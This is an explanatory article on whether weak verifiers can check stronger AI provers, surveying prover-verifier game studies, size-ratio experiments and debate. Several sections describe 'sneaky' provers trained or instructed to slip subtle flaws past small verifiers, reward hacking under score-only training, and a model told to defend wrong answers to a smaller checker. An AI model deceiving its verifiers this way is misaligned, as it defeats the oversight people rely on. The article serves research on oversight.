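# Can small verifiers withstand provers far stronger than themselves?

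## What does it mean for a weak verifier to withstand a stronger prover?

A verifier is a person, program or AI model that accepts or rejects a claim. A prover is the system that produces the claim and tries to get it accepted. Complexity theorists have studied such pairs since the 1980s as interactive proofs, usually with a verifier much weaker than the prover. AI safety researchers took up the idea because people, and the smaller models they trust, increasingly have to judge work they could not have done themselves.

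*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an everyday example, in which a conference organiser checks a chatbot's claim that a schedule contains no conflicts. Short of time, the organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, such as a speaker's free hours, and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule breaks any requirement, this check exposes a fault with probability at least 1/J. The chatbot's wording can't lower that probability, because the organiser chooses the requirement by chance. Spot checks are less reliable when there are few faults. If the organiser checks 29 of 100 requirements at random, the chance of missing every fault is less than 5% when the schedule breaks ten requirements, but 71% when it breaks only one.

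*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses a running example in which a powerful AI system writes code to a specification, and a weaker but trusted model, which could not have written the code, must decide whether the code meets it. The verifier can also be a person with little time. In OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4-family models (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*), contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school maths problem.

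### Completeness and soundness

A verifier can fail by turning away a true claim or by letting a false one through. Completeness is the property that it accepts correct claims from an honest prover, and soundness is the property that it rejects false claims. Hammond and Adam-Day give the standard definitions, which allow a small error on each side. Write S for the set of true claims, c for the completeness error and s for the soundness error:

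- **Completeness:** if x is in S, the verifier accepts x from the honest prover with probability at least 1 − c.
- **Soundness:** if x is not in S, the verifier rejects x with probability at least 1 − s, whichever prover submits it.

They also require c + s < 1. A verifier that ignores the claim and accepts at random with probability a has c = 1 − a and s = a, which sum to 1, so the condition rules out guessing. It also rules out a verifier that rejects everything, which is perfectly sound but useless because it never accepts a true claim.

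The definitions of completeness and soundness differ in a way that helps the verifier. Completeness only has to hold for one honest prover, who can try to be clear, while soundness has to hold for every prover in some set, including those that try to mislead.

Experiments usually report a false acceptance rate, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. This rate is an average over a collection of wrong solutions, and it depends heavily on where they came from. A verifier that catches nearly all honest mistakes may do far worse on errors selected to be convincing. The soundness error s is a stricter measure because it bounds the chance of accepting each individual false claim. The protocol of Zhang and colleagues has a bound of this kind, without averaging over tasks, provided that the application comes with limits on how often each check passes a false claim and how often the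 human checker makes a mistake.

### Sound against which provers?

Published definitions of soundness differ in the provers they cover. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) require the verifier to give a score of zero to every possible text that ends in a wrong answer. Their formula does not mention a prover, but it covers provers of any ability because it applies to every text a prover could write.

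Kirchner and colleagues set a weaker requirement, that the verifier reject wrong solutions from any prover in the same model family as the honest one, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training method. Neural networks can't meet even this requirement, and in the experiments they relax it further, to robustness against a limited set of attacks that stay fairly close to honest solutions.

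A verifier can be sound against three sets of provers, each inside the next: the attacks that someone has actually tried, every prover of a given class, and every possible prover. Soundness against a larger set implies soundness against a smaller one, but not the reverse. The highest false acceptance rate in a test is therefore only a lower bound on the highest rate that the whole class could achieve, which is itself a lower bound for all provers. One successful attack proves that a verifier is unsound, but any number of failed attacks leaves open whether an untried one would succeed. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no simple way to tell whether their verifiers resist every dishonest prover in the family they consider.

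In ordinary quality control, testing a verifier against the attacks already tried may be enough, since future errors will look much like present ones. Overseeing a much stronger system is harder because the prover that matters may not exist yet, so nobody can test against it or say with confidence which class it will belong to. Its developers may change the architecture or the training method, and it may try attacks that no current model would. An overseer then has to extrapolate from weaker provers or find an argument that does not depend on the prover's ability. Such arguments, including proofs of soundness against provers with unlimited computing power, exist for some kinds of claims. Soundness against every possible prover is a somewhat stricter standard than safety requires, since any real system has finite resources, but it is much closer to what safety requires than a list of failed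 attacks.

### What "stronger" can mean

Studies of weak verifiers use at least three measures of the prover's advantage.

One measure of a model's strength is pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in its initial training on text. The size ratio is the verifier's pretraining compute divided by the prover's. At a ratio of 10⁻³, the prover took a thousand times as much compute to pretrain as the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues vary this ratio, which suits comparisons between models from a single family.

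A prover can also be stronger in general ability. The capability gap is then the difference between prover and verifier on some broad measure, such as a benchmark score or an Elo rating, as used in chess. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Under the Elo formula, a player rated D points below its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), so a gap of 400 points leaves the weaker side about a 9% chance. That figure applies to the contest that produced the ratings. A model that loses most Arena votes may still succeed as a verifier, so Engels and colleagues fit separate ratings for each oversight task. They also note that Arena scores may partly reflect what people like to read.

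The remaining measure is search effort, meaning how many candidate solutions the prover samples, or how many training steps it takes, before it submits something. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one bad solution in a thousand. If a prover submits a thousand independent bad solutions, the verifier has a 63% chance of accepting at least one, even if the prover is no larger or cleverer than the verifier.

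These measures can rank the same models differently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many tasks, including coding and search. It attributes this to better post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason. Epoch roughly estimates that the new methods achieved the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. A size ratio would wrongly rank GPT-4.5 as the stronger model. Search effort can also make up for size. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) cites several studies in which smaller models compete with larger ones when given enough compute while answering.

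A verifier that withstands a prover a thousand times its size may still fail against a prover of its own size that gets a thousand times as many attempts. Results for one measure of prover strength, such as size, can't be converted into results for another, such as number of attempts, and few studies vary more than one measure.

### Why less ability might be enough

A weak verifier might withstand a stronger prover because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Factoring is the clearest example. As Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. The checker only has to multiply the proposed factors, and the prover's ability doesn't affect whether their product is correct.

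Checking can be harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. The writer can choose an easy case, while the checker has to handle any program. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes a related point about exam questions. The more correct answers a question has, the easier it is to produce one, but the checker still has to tell right from wrong in borderline cases.

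Because the definitions are lopsided, the verifier does not have to judge every program. It can require a form that makes halting obvious, such as a loop with a counter that runs down to zero, and reject everything else. The verifier stays sound, and an honest prover can still satisfy it by writing in that form, but it rejects many programs that do halt. Some claims cannot be put in a form that is easy to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet, which takes one sentence to propose and years to test, however the sentence is worded.

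Language models are often better at checking solutions than at writing them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved open-ended problems in advanced mathematics and then marked their own steps. On all but a few problems, they judged steps correctly, according to human annotators, more often than they had written correct steps. But the solutions were not written to deceive a verifier, so the result is evidence about average accuracy and hardly any evidence about soundness. A verifier also seems to need some minimum competence. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer. The verdicts separated good answers from bad in the chemistry and physics parts of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, they were close to chance, which the paper attributes to the verifier's lack of knowledge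 in the field.

### The prover-verifier game

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether two neural networks could discover a good checking procedure for a weak verifier by playing against each other. The result would be a learned verifier, whose judgment comes from training on examples rather than from a procedure that someone wrote.

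In their game, the verifier sees a yes-or-no question and a message from the prover, and tries to answer correctly. The prover tries to get the verifier to answer "yes", whatever the truth. When the correct answer is "yes", the two players have the same goal, which pushes them towards completeness. When it is "no", they are opponents, which pushes the verifier towards soundness.

Whether this works depends on who commits to a strategy first. In a toy version, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prover wants the verifier to guess 1. Suppose the prover must commit first, either to reporting the bit truthfully or to always sending a meaningless symbol. If it reports truthfully, the verifier learns to read its messages and gives no credence to 1 whenever the bit is 0, so the prover's penalty under the game's scoring is unlimited. If it always sends the meaningless symbol, the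 verifier can only guess, and the prover's penalty is small. The prover therefore prefers to tell the verifier nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", and they prove that every version of the game in which the prover commits first has bad equilibria, meaning stable outcomes in which the procedure is not both sound and complete.

Now suppose the verifier moves first, committing to a rule before it sees the particular question. It announces that it will accept only the message "1", which the prover can send only when the bit is 1. The prover's best reply is to send that message whenever it can, so the verifier never errs. The general proof works the same way. Once the prover has replied, a complete and sound rule leaves the verifier with zero loss and any other rule leaves it with some, so a verifier that moves first picks a complete and sound rule. When both players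 choose at once, such a rule is again an equilibrium, but so is the useless outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover.

The verifier-first order is also the natural model of oversight, since a strong prover may study the checking rule and then give its best reply. However, the theorem assumes that a perfect rule exists among those the verifier can adopt, and it is unclear whether a small network can represent such a rule. Hammond and Adam-Day also found that equilibria no longer reliably match good procedures once the verifier may make occasional errors. In their counterexample, one true claim appears much more often than any other input. To be right about that claim, a verifier that minimises its average loss leans towards accepting everything, including false claims. They repair the theorem by scoring both players on the worst input instead of the average one.

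Training complicates the question because the verifier changes too. Kirchner and colleagues train a new verifier in every round on solutions from earlier provers. They reward the prover for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when it plays a "helpful" role, and of incorrect solutions when it plays a "sneaky" one. Kim and Lee use a similar scheme, and their sneaky model needed more training steps to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first. This retraining depends on an answer key to show which accepted solutions were wrong. Both teams had one, but an overseer of a much stronger system may not. The verifier also stays fixed within each round while the prover searches, and a verifier in everyday use is fixed too, at least until someone notices a failure and retrains it.

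Anil and colleagues tested this by freezing the trained verifier, then either training the prover further against it or using a numerical optimiser to adjust the messages. In one task, the verifier had to decide the colour of a plus sign in a ten-by-ten-pixel image but could see only part of the image. The frozen verifier rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages, while a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper calls these figures both "precision" and "specificity", but only specificity, the share of false claims rejected, fits the numbers.) These results come from the best of four training runs, and Anil and colleagues warn that the verifier might still accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

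## What happened when OpenAI attacked verifiers much smaller than the prover?

Anil and colleagues tried the prover-verifier game on small networks and toy images. Kirchner and colleagues applied it to language models solving school maths problems. Their verifiers ranged from models with a ten-thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute to models the same size as the prover. This is still the main experiment on size ratios, and no published study seems to have repeated it across the full range.

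OpenAI started from a side effect of ordinary training. When it rewarded a prover only for correct final answers, the prover's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked the same problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less heavily optimised ones. So a verifier can fail to follow a stronger prover's solutions even when the prover isn't rewarded for misleading it.

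In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found a similar but weaker tendency among 12 openly available reasoning models. They gave small models the opening part of a larger model's reasoning and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked eleventh in helping small models. The correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was only −0.39, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, was the most helpful. They used only reasoning that had led to correct answers, so their result applies to completeness, not soundness.

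### How the training worked

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems, each with one known answer. A program marked each solution only by its final answer, so a solution with faulty steps but the right answer counted as correct. They added 100,000 problems from ChatGPT and split the collection randomly in half, training the prover on one half and the verifier on the other, so that the verifier couldn't memorise the answers to the problems on which it would score the prover.

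Both players had a little extra training on mathematical text before the game began. As Kim and Lee point out, OpenAI did not reveal the models' sizes, so outsiders know only the ratio.

Each round starts with the verifier. It sees two solutions to the same problem, z₁ and z₂, one right and one wrong, and gives each a score V. The training treats

σ(V(z₁) − V(z₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

as the verifier's probability that z₁ is the right one. It adjusts the verifier so that this probability is high when z₁ is right and low when z₂ is. A small penalty keeps the scores close to zero. The trained verifier can rank solutions, but it has no fixed score above which it accepts one.

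In round 0 all the solutions come from the original prover, so the wrong ones are mistakes rather than attempts to fool the verifier. Later rounds mix in solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones from each. Both models go back to their original weights at the start of every round. Only the collection of solutions changes, so a trick that fooled the verifier in one round becomes a labelled example for the verifier in the next.

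OpenAI then keeps the verifier fixed and trains the prover with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. A single model plays both the helpful and the sneaky role, assigned at random for each problem. In the sneaky role, it is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid.

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover:

- Signed relative convincingness compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If the verifier scores a solution above the group's average, the prover gains the difference when the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and loses it otherwise. Any other solution earns −1.
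- Correctness-gated convincingness pays the verifier's score if the solution suits the role, and a fixed −2 if it does not.
- The score-only reward pays the verifier's score whether the solution is right or wrong, and there are no roles. Kirchner and colleagues call this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.

Suppose a sneaky prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier gives them scores that average 1. The rewards would be:

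| Solution | Answer | Verifier's score | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Score-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | right | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| C | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | right | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The signed relative reward favours only A, which is both wrong and unusually convincing. This reward doesn't quite fit the theory behind the game, because Kirchner and colleagues' version of the verifier-first theorem assumes that a solution that suits the role always earns more than one that doesn't. C suits the sneaky role and D does not, yet both earn −1. The researchers accepted the mismatch because training worked better when the reward put convincingness first.

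The correctness-gated reward is closer to the theory but worked less well. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the number began to rise only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without checking the maths. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Under the correctness-gated reward, it could tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the signed relative reward, its guesses were almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance in the last round. A verifier that relies on style may do well in training and then fail as soon as a prover changes its style.

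### Results by size ratio

The most detailed results are for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, trained with the signed relative reward. Within each round, the prover became steadily more convincing in both roles. In the early rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but this took more training steps with each successive round.

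The flaws also became subtler. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1 the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but gave 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3 all its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and got 75 for the father. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion still scored very low, so a strong checker could still find the flaw.

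Training went similarly for verifiers with between 1/1,000 and about 1/63 of the prover's compute. At 1/10,000, it became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One such prover, given the problem about Shawna's father, wrote sentence after sentence about introducing "useful notations" and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. Presumably this verifier gave high scores to such padding.

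When the verifier was as large as the prover (a ratio of 1), the provers solved problems well but wrote poorly legible solutions, and the verifier did not grow more robust from round to round. This is surprising if one expects a smaller gap to help the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. For the smallest verifier, they suggest that checking may be impossible below some level of ability. They tested neither explanation. A verifier that fails to improve may still be hard to fool, since it may have been fairly robust to begin with.

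Kirchner and colleagues also warn that poor settings may have caused the failures at both ends. The main setting they tuned was the share of the verifier's training data that came from each earlier round. They chose its value at a ratio of 10⁻³, based on whether the verifier's robustness rose across rounds, and reused it at the other sizes. The rise at 10⁻³ is therefore partly a product of that choice. The range of workable ratios is also uncertain at both ends, because better settings might have prevented the failures there.

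### Attacks by separate provers

The number of steps might also have risen because training in the helpful role interfered with the sneaky role, since both provers were one model with two prompts. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers that played only the sneaky role, and set them against the fixed verifiers from five rounds of training. They ran three attacks, one with each reward.

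With the signed relative and correctness-gated rewards, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored, on average, as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The score-only attack counted as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

Larger verifiers were harder to beat. At a ratio of 10⁻², where the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps on any verifier after round 0, so one round of practice against deceptive solutions was enough to resist them. At 10⁻³, the signed relative and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

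This is encouraging evidence for small verifiers, but it doesn't give a false acceptance rate, because the success criterion compares average scores. An attack would count as a failure if its wrong solutions scored slightly lower on average than correct ones, even if many of the wrong ones outscored a typical correct one. An overseer who set a threshold low enough to accept most honest work could then accept many false claims too.

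The step limit also matters, because a prover that has found no exploit after 8,000 steps might find one after 20,000. Kirchner and colleagues interpret the step counts to mean that fooling a later verifier takes more compute. That is useful against an attacker with limited compute, but less reassuring about an AI developer's own training runs, which may last much longer.

A failed score-only attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a failure of either of the other two. The score-only prover gains nothing from being wrong, so it may learn to solve problems correctly and never look hard for false solutions. The signed relative prover does look for them, but its reward was also used in the verifier's training. Only the correctness-gated attack combined a deliberate search for wrong answers with a reward new to the verifier, and it did worst against the 10⁻³ verifiers. The verifiers' robustness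 may have carried over to a new kind of attacker, or the correctness-gated reward may just train poor attackers, as its record in the main training suggests. Kirchner and colleagues say a fuller test would add standard attacks from adversarial robustness research, including some that use the verifier's internal workings.

They also tested the verifiers against search, without further training. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem from each round's helpful prover, formed groups of n that were half right and half wrong, and checked whether the verifier gave its highest score to a right one. Verifiers from later rounds did better. But the wrong solutions came from a prover trained to be correct, so the test covers mistakes that happen to fool the verifier among many attempts, not deliberate deception.

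### Training on the verifier's score alone

In a separate series of runs, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and used the score-only reward in every round. Developers commonly train chatbots in a similar way, using a learned model of human preferences to give the score. The researchers trained each prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added right and wrong solutions from throughout the run to the next verifier's training data.

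They did this for verifier-to-prover size ratios from 10⁻⁴ to 1. At nearly every size, verifiers from later rounds generally lasted longer before the prover's accuracy collapsed, though some at 10⁻³ did worse than earlier ones. Up to a ratio of 10⁻², larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before a prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. Verifiers with ratios between 3 × 10⁻³ and 10⁻² gained most from the repeated rounds. Those at 10⁻³ or below gained less, as did the one as large as the prover.

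Kirchner and colleagues then attacked two of these verifiers, at ratios of 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³, with provers rewarded for making wrong answers convincing. Robustness to these attacks rose in some rounds and not in others. Training against a prover that drifted into error therefore gave only inconsistent protection against provers trained to mislead.

### Human judges

The experiment also included human verifiers, who were not told whether their judgments were right. In the main study, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgments of solutions from the helpful provers and the comparison models. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds.

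People judged the sneaky prover's solutions fairly well at first but less accurately in later rounds. The same training that helped people check honest work seems to have made false solutions harder for them to spot, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. The evidence for the decline is weak because it comes from a pilot study of ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results.

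### What the size ratio leaves open

Kirchner and colleagues changed the size of the verifier and kept the prover the same. Their results therefore show what an overseer gains from a larger verifier, but not what happens to a given verifier as provers grow.

A verifier pretrained with 1/100 of the prover's compute withstood the attacks after round 0, but one with 1/1,000 did not. The published results fit two explanations: robustness may depend on the ratio of verifier to prover compute, or on how well the verifier understands school maths. If the ratio matters, the larger verifier may become as easy to exploit as the smaller one was when a new prover uses ten times the compute, and the trusted verifier would have to grow with every new prover. If understanding matters, the same verifier may hold up as well as before. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later varied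 the prover instead, by training models of three sizes against one weak verifier.

Hammond and Adam-Day extended the game to verifiers that can question the prover, but they too varied only the verifier's size. They did this on a toy task, deciding whether two small graphs (sets of points joined by lines) have the same structure. Larger verifiers did better, and a trained prover helped most when the verifier could not do the task alone but could learn to do it by asking questions. In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged whether short programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover. After eight rounds of training, the best versions of the game made the verifier about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. That experiment used only one pair of models, so it can't show how the gap between them affects the results.

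The attackers in the OpenAI experiment all came from the GPT-4 family, to which Kirchner and colleagues had limited their definition of soundness. Training also slightly penalised each one for moving away from its starting behaviour, which may have kept it from finding stranger solutions that the verifier would have accepted. Neither the definition nor the tests cover larger provers or provers with a different architecture.

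School maths is a favourable setting for a small verifier because the problems are easy and their solutions fairly standardised. The verifier may be able to solve many of them itself, in which case it can reject a wrong answer without following the prover's argument. This doesn't help with claims the verifier can't work out itself, which matter most in overseeing a stronger system.

Retraining the verifier depends on the answer key, which also helped set the prover's reward in two of the three attacks. For problems without known answers, Kirchner and colleagues suggest using signals such as agreement between several solutions, or training on subjects with known answers and hoping the skill carries over. They tried neither, and because they used only one dataset, they could not measure whether robustness transfers between subjects.

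### Kim and Lee's separate translator

OpenAI reported that training the helpful prover to write for a small verifier improved its accuracy only half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". They suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem in its own way and a second model write up the solution for the verifier.

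Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver for correctness, then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the final answer. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator keeps the wrong answer, and a sound verifier should reject the result. A sneaky translator sees the correct answer in advance and tries to write a convincing case for a wrong one.

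Their solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, had about a fifth as many. This gap is far narrower than most of those OpenAI tested, although parameter counts don't convert directly into pretraining compute, which also depends on how much text each model was trained on. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared.

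For comparison, Kim and Lee trained an ordinary prover by a method close to that of Kirchner and colleagues, but they used a different training algorithm and gave the sneaky prover the correct answers. This is the closest to a published replication. The ordinary prover reached only 22.3%, which agrees with the original finding that training for legibility lowers accuracy. Kim and Lee add that this prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the loss. By round 4 the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores, even after eight passes through the training data. The verifier therefore also grew more robust with different models, but Kim and Lee tested this with only one pair of sizes. In a brief trial of the translator system with a smaller verifier, of half a billion parameters, legibility showed little visible improvement.

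Kim and Lee ran no study with human judges, and one of their printed examples raises a doubt about how checkable the translations are. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. In round 8, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then answers 168 without writing down the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but answers 126. The written steps barely differ, so to tell the right answer from the wrong one, a verifier has to work out for itself that the problem calls for a sum. That is easy here, but it would not be on a problem the verifier couldn't solve.

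They did not test robustness to stronger provers. The translator was the same size in every run, and unlike Kirchner and colleagues, they did not train separate attackers against the finished verifier.

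## How does a verifier's accuracy fall as the prover's lead grows?

OpenAI's experiment did not show how a given verifier's accuracy changes as provers improve. Other researchers have tested this by giving verifiers work from provers of different strengths. They did not train any prover against the verifier, so their studies probably understate how often a prover trained to exploit it would succeed.

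### Honest mistakes

The broadest of these studies, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), looks at ordinary errors by models that are trying to be right. Fifteen language models each judged solutions written by all 15. Fourteen were openly available models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. There were 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning about written passages and science questions, all with known answers. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and the researchers drew eight of these for checking, four right and four wrong where possible. The verifier saw the problem and one solution but no answer key, reasoned in writing and then gave a verdict.

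In tests by Zhou and colleagues, verifiers missed more errors as the provers got stronger. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and for nearly all the verifiers. Harder problems are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers compared provers only on problems that every prover had got wrong at least once. They also found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and the share of errors that verifiers caught.

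Zhou and colleagues ranked the models by the share of problems they could solve, and false acceptance followed that ranking. Measuring the prover's lead by model size would have put the verifier ahead of Qwen3-32B, which often fooled it despite having fewer than half as many parameters.

Zhou and colleagues explain the trend by the kinds of mistakes models make. A weak prover often makes surface errors, such as contradicting itself, which a verifier can notice without understanding the problem well. A strong prover is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from it, so the rest of the solution is consistent. Zhou and colleagues first saw this in individual solutions. They then had a separate model look for surface errors in a large sample, and it found fewer in solutions from more capable provers. This is a correlation across models, so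 it doesn't prove that the lack of surface errors caused the false acceptances, but it fits what the verifiers wrote.

Verifiers also tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, a shortcut that fails when they can't solve the problem. This led them to reject correct work on hard problems, where 39% of false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

Verifiers accepted most correct solutions from every prover, and almost all of them from the strongest. When a verifier accepts most solutions, right or wrong, its verdict is nearly worthless, but a user may not notice. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution. If a weak prover is right half the time and the verifier accepts 32% of its wrong solutions, about 76% of the accepted solutions are right, up from 50% without the check. If a strong prover is right 90% of the time and the verifier accepts 83%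 of its wrong solutions, just under 92% of the accepted solutions are right. The accepted work is more reliable in the second case, but almost entirely because the prover is better. The verifier would offer little protection if the strong prover stopped trying to be right.

A more capable verifier helps less on hard problems and against strong provers. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on maths problems of medium difficulty rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve problems, but on hard ones it levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, shrank as the provers got stronger, because both verifiers missed more errors. With strong provers, discarding the solutions that a verifier rejected raised the accuracy of the remaining ones by at most about ten percentage points, whichever of the two verifiers was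 used. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact levels are out of date, but the pattern is less likely to be, since it depends on how a prover's mistakes change as it improves.

Even a verifier more capable than the prover accepts some flawed proofs. The 2025 paper *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* describes a test in which GPT-5 graded 48 proofs that GPT-OSS, a weaker OpenAI model, had written for two hard problems from that year's US mathematical olympiad. All 48 contained serious errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven (15%). This error rate matters most when correct proofs are rare. At that rate, if only one proof in a hundred is correct and the verifier accepts it, more than nine in ten of the accepted proofs will be wrong.

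A verifier's false acceptance rate depends on where the errors come from, so *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that developers should measure it on errors from the prover they plan to check, not on artificial errors or another model's.

The same paper shows why repeating a check may not help. Its model gives each wrong solution its own probability of being accepted. Suppose a verifier accepts half of all wrong solutions on average. If each wrong solution has a 50% chance of passing each check, about 3% will pass all five of five checks. If half of them always pass and the rest never do, 50% will pass all five.

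### Provers told to defend a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues tested a prover that deliberately argues for false claims, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. For each of 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science test GPQA, they gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. They did not tell Haiku about this instruction. Haiku could question Sonnet for up to 12 rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer.

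Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false answers, or 6.1%. In a second run, the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18, or 9.1%, but the difference could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues say that these rates do not bound the worst case. They cover two instructions to one prover, whereas soundness has to hold for every strategy, including ones that adapt to the verifier's questions. Haiku also made up its questions as it went along, and their chance of exposing a false claim is unknown, unlike that of the conference organiser's random checks. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a defence that would convince Haiku of a false claim nearly every time.

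Haiku's general reluctance to accept answers also partly explains the low rates. When Sonnet answered the same questions honestly, Haiku accepted only 101 of its 151 correct first answers (67%) without a change of answer. It also accepted 7 of the 47 wrong ones (15%), a higher rate than in either test with a deceptive prover. Forty-seven errors are too few for a firm comparison, but the difference may arise because honest errors come mostly from questions that Sonnet finds hard, and Haiku probably finds them hard too. The deceptive runs covered all 198 questions, including many on which Haiku may have known the right answer. A reassuring average over easy and hard claims can therefore hide poor performance on the claims for which an overseer most needs the verifier.

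*Trust but Verify* found that Haiku's verdicts on Humanity's Last Exam were close to chance, which supports this reading. The test used 513 multiple-choice questions, with Sonnet and Haiku in the same roles and Sonnet answering honestly. Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones. Only 15% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 22% of the others, though the gap could be due to chance. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted claims it could not assess at all.

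A stronger pair did much better on the same questions. With GPT-5.5 as the prover, Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier accepted 73% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones. Gemini's verdicts were far more useful than Haiku's even though its false acceptance rate was slightly higher, so a false acceptance rate is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate for right answers.

The stronger pair's results also varied by subject. In maths, 77% of the answers Gemini accepted were right, compared with 28% of the answers it didn't accept. In engineering, the accepted answers were less accurate than the others, though there were only 25 questions. General ability is therefore a rough guide to whether a verifier can check a particular claim. These runs can't separate the effect of the verifier's knowledge from that of the prover's lead, because both models changed from one pair to the next.

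### Adding a second strong model

A weak verifier may do better if another strong model criticises the prover's claim. In debate, two models argue before a weaker judge, and theoretical work has examined when this should favour the truth. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simple version in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, a second instance of the same model said whether it agreed, and a weaker model then judged the solution. The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

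The experiment used five pairs of models. In three, adding the critic reduced the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with letting the prover argue alone. The judge rejected about as many correct solutions as it did without the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic did not measurably change the accuracy of the verdicts.

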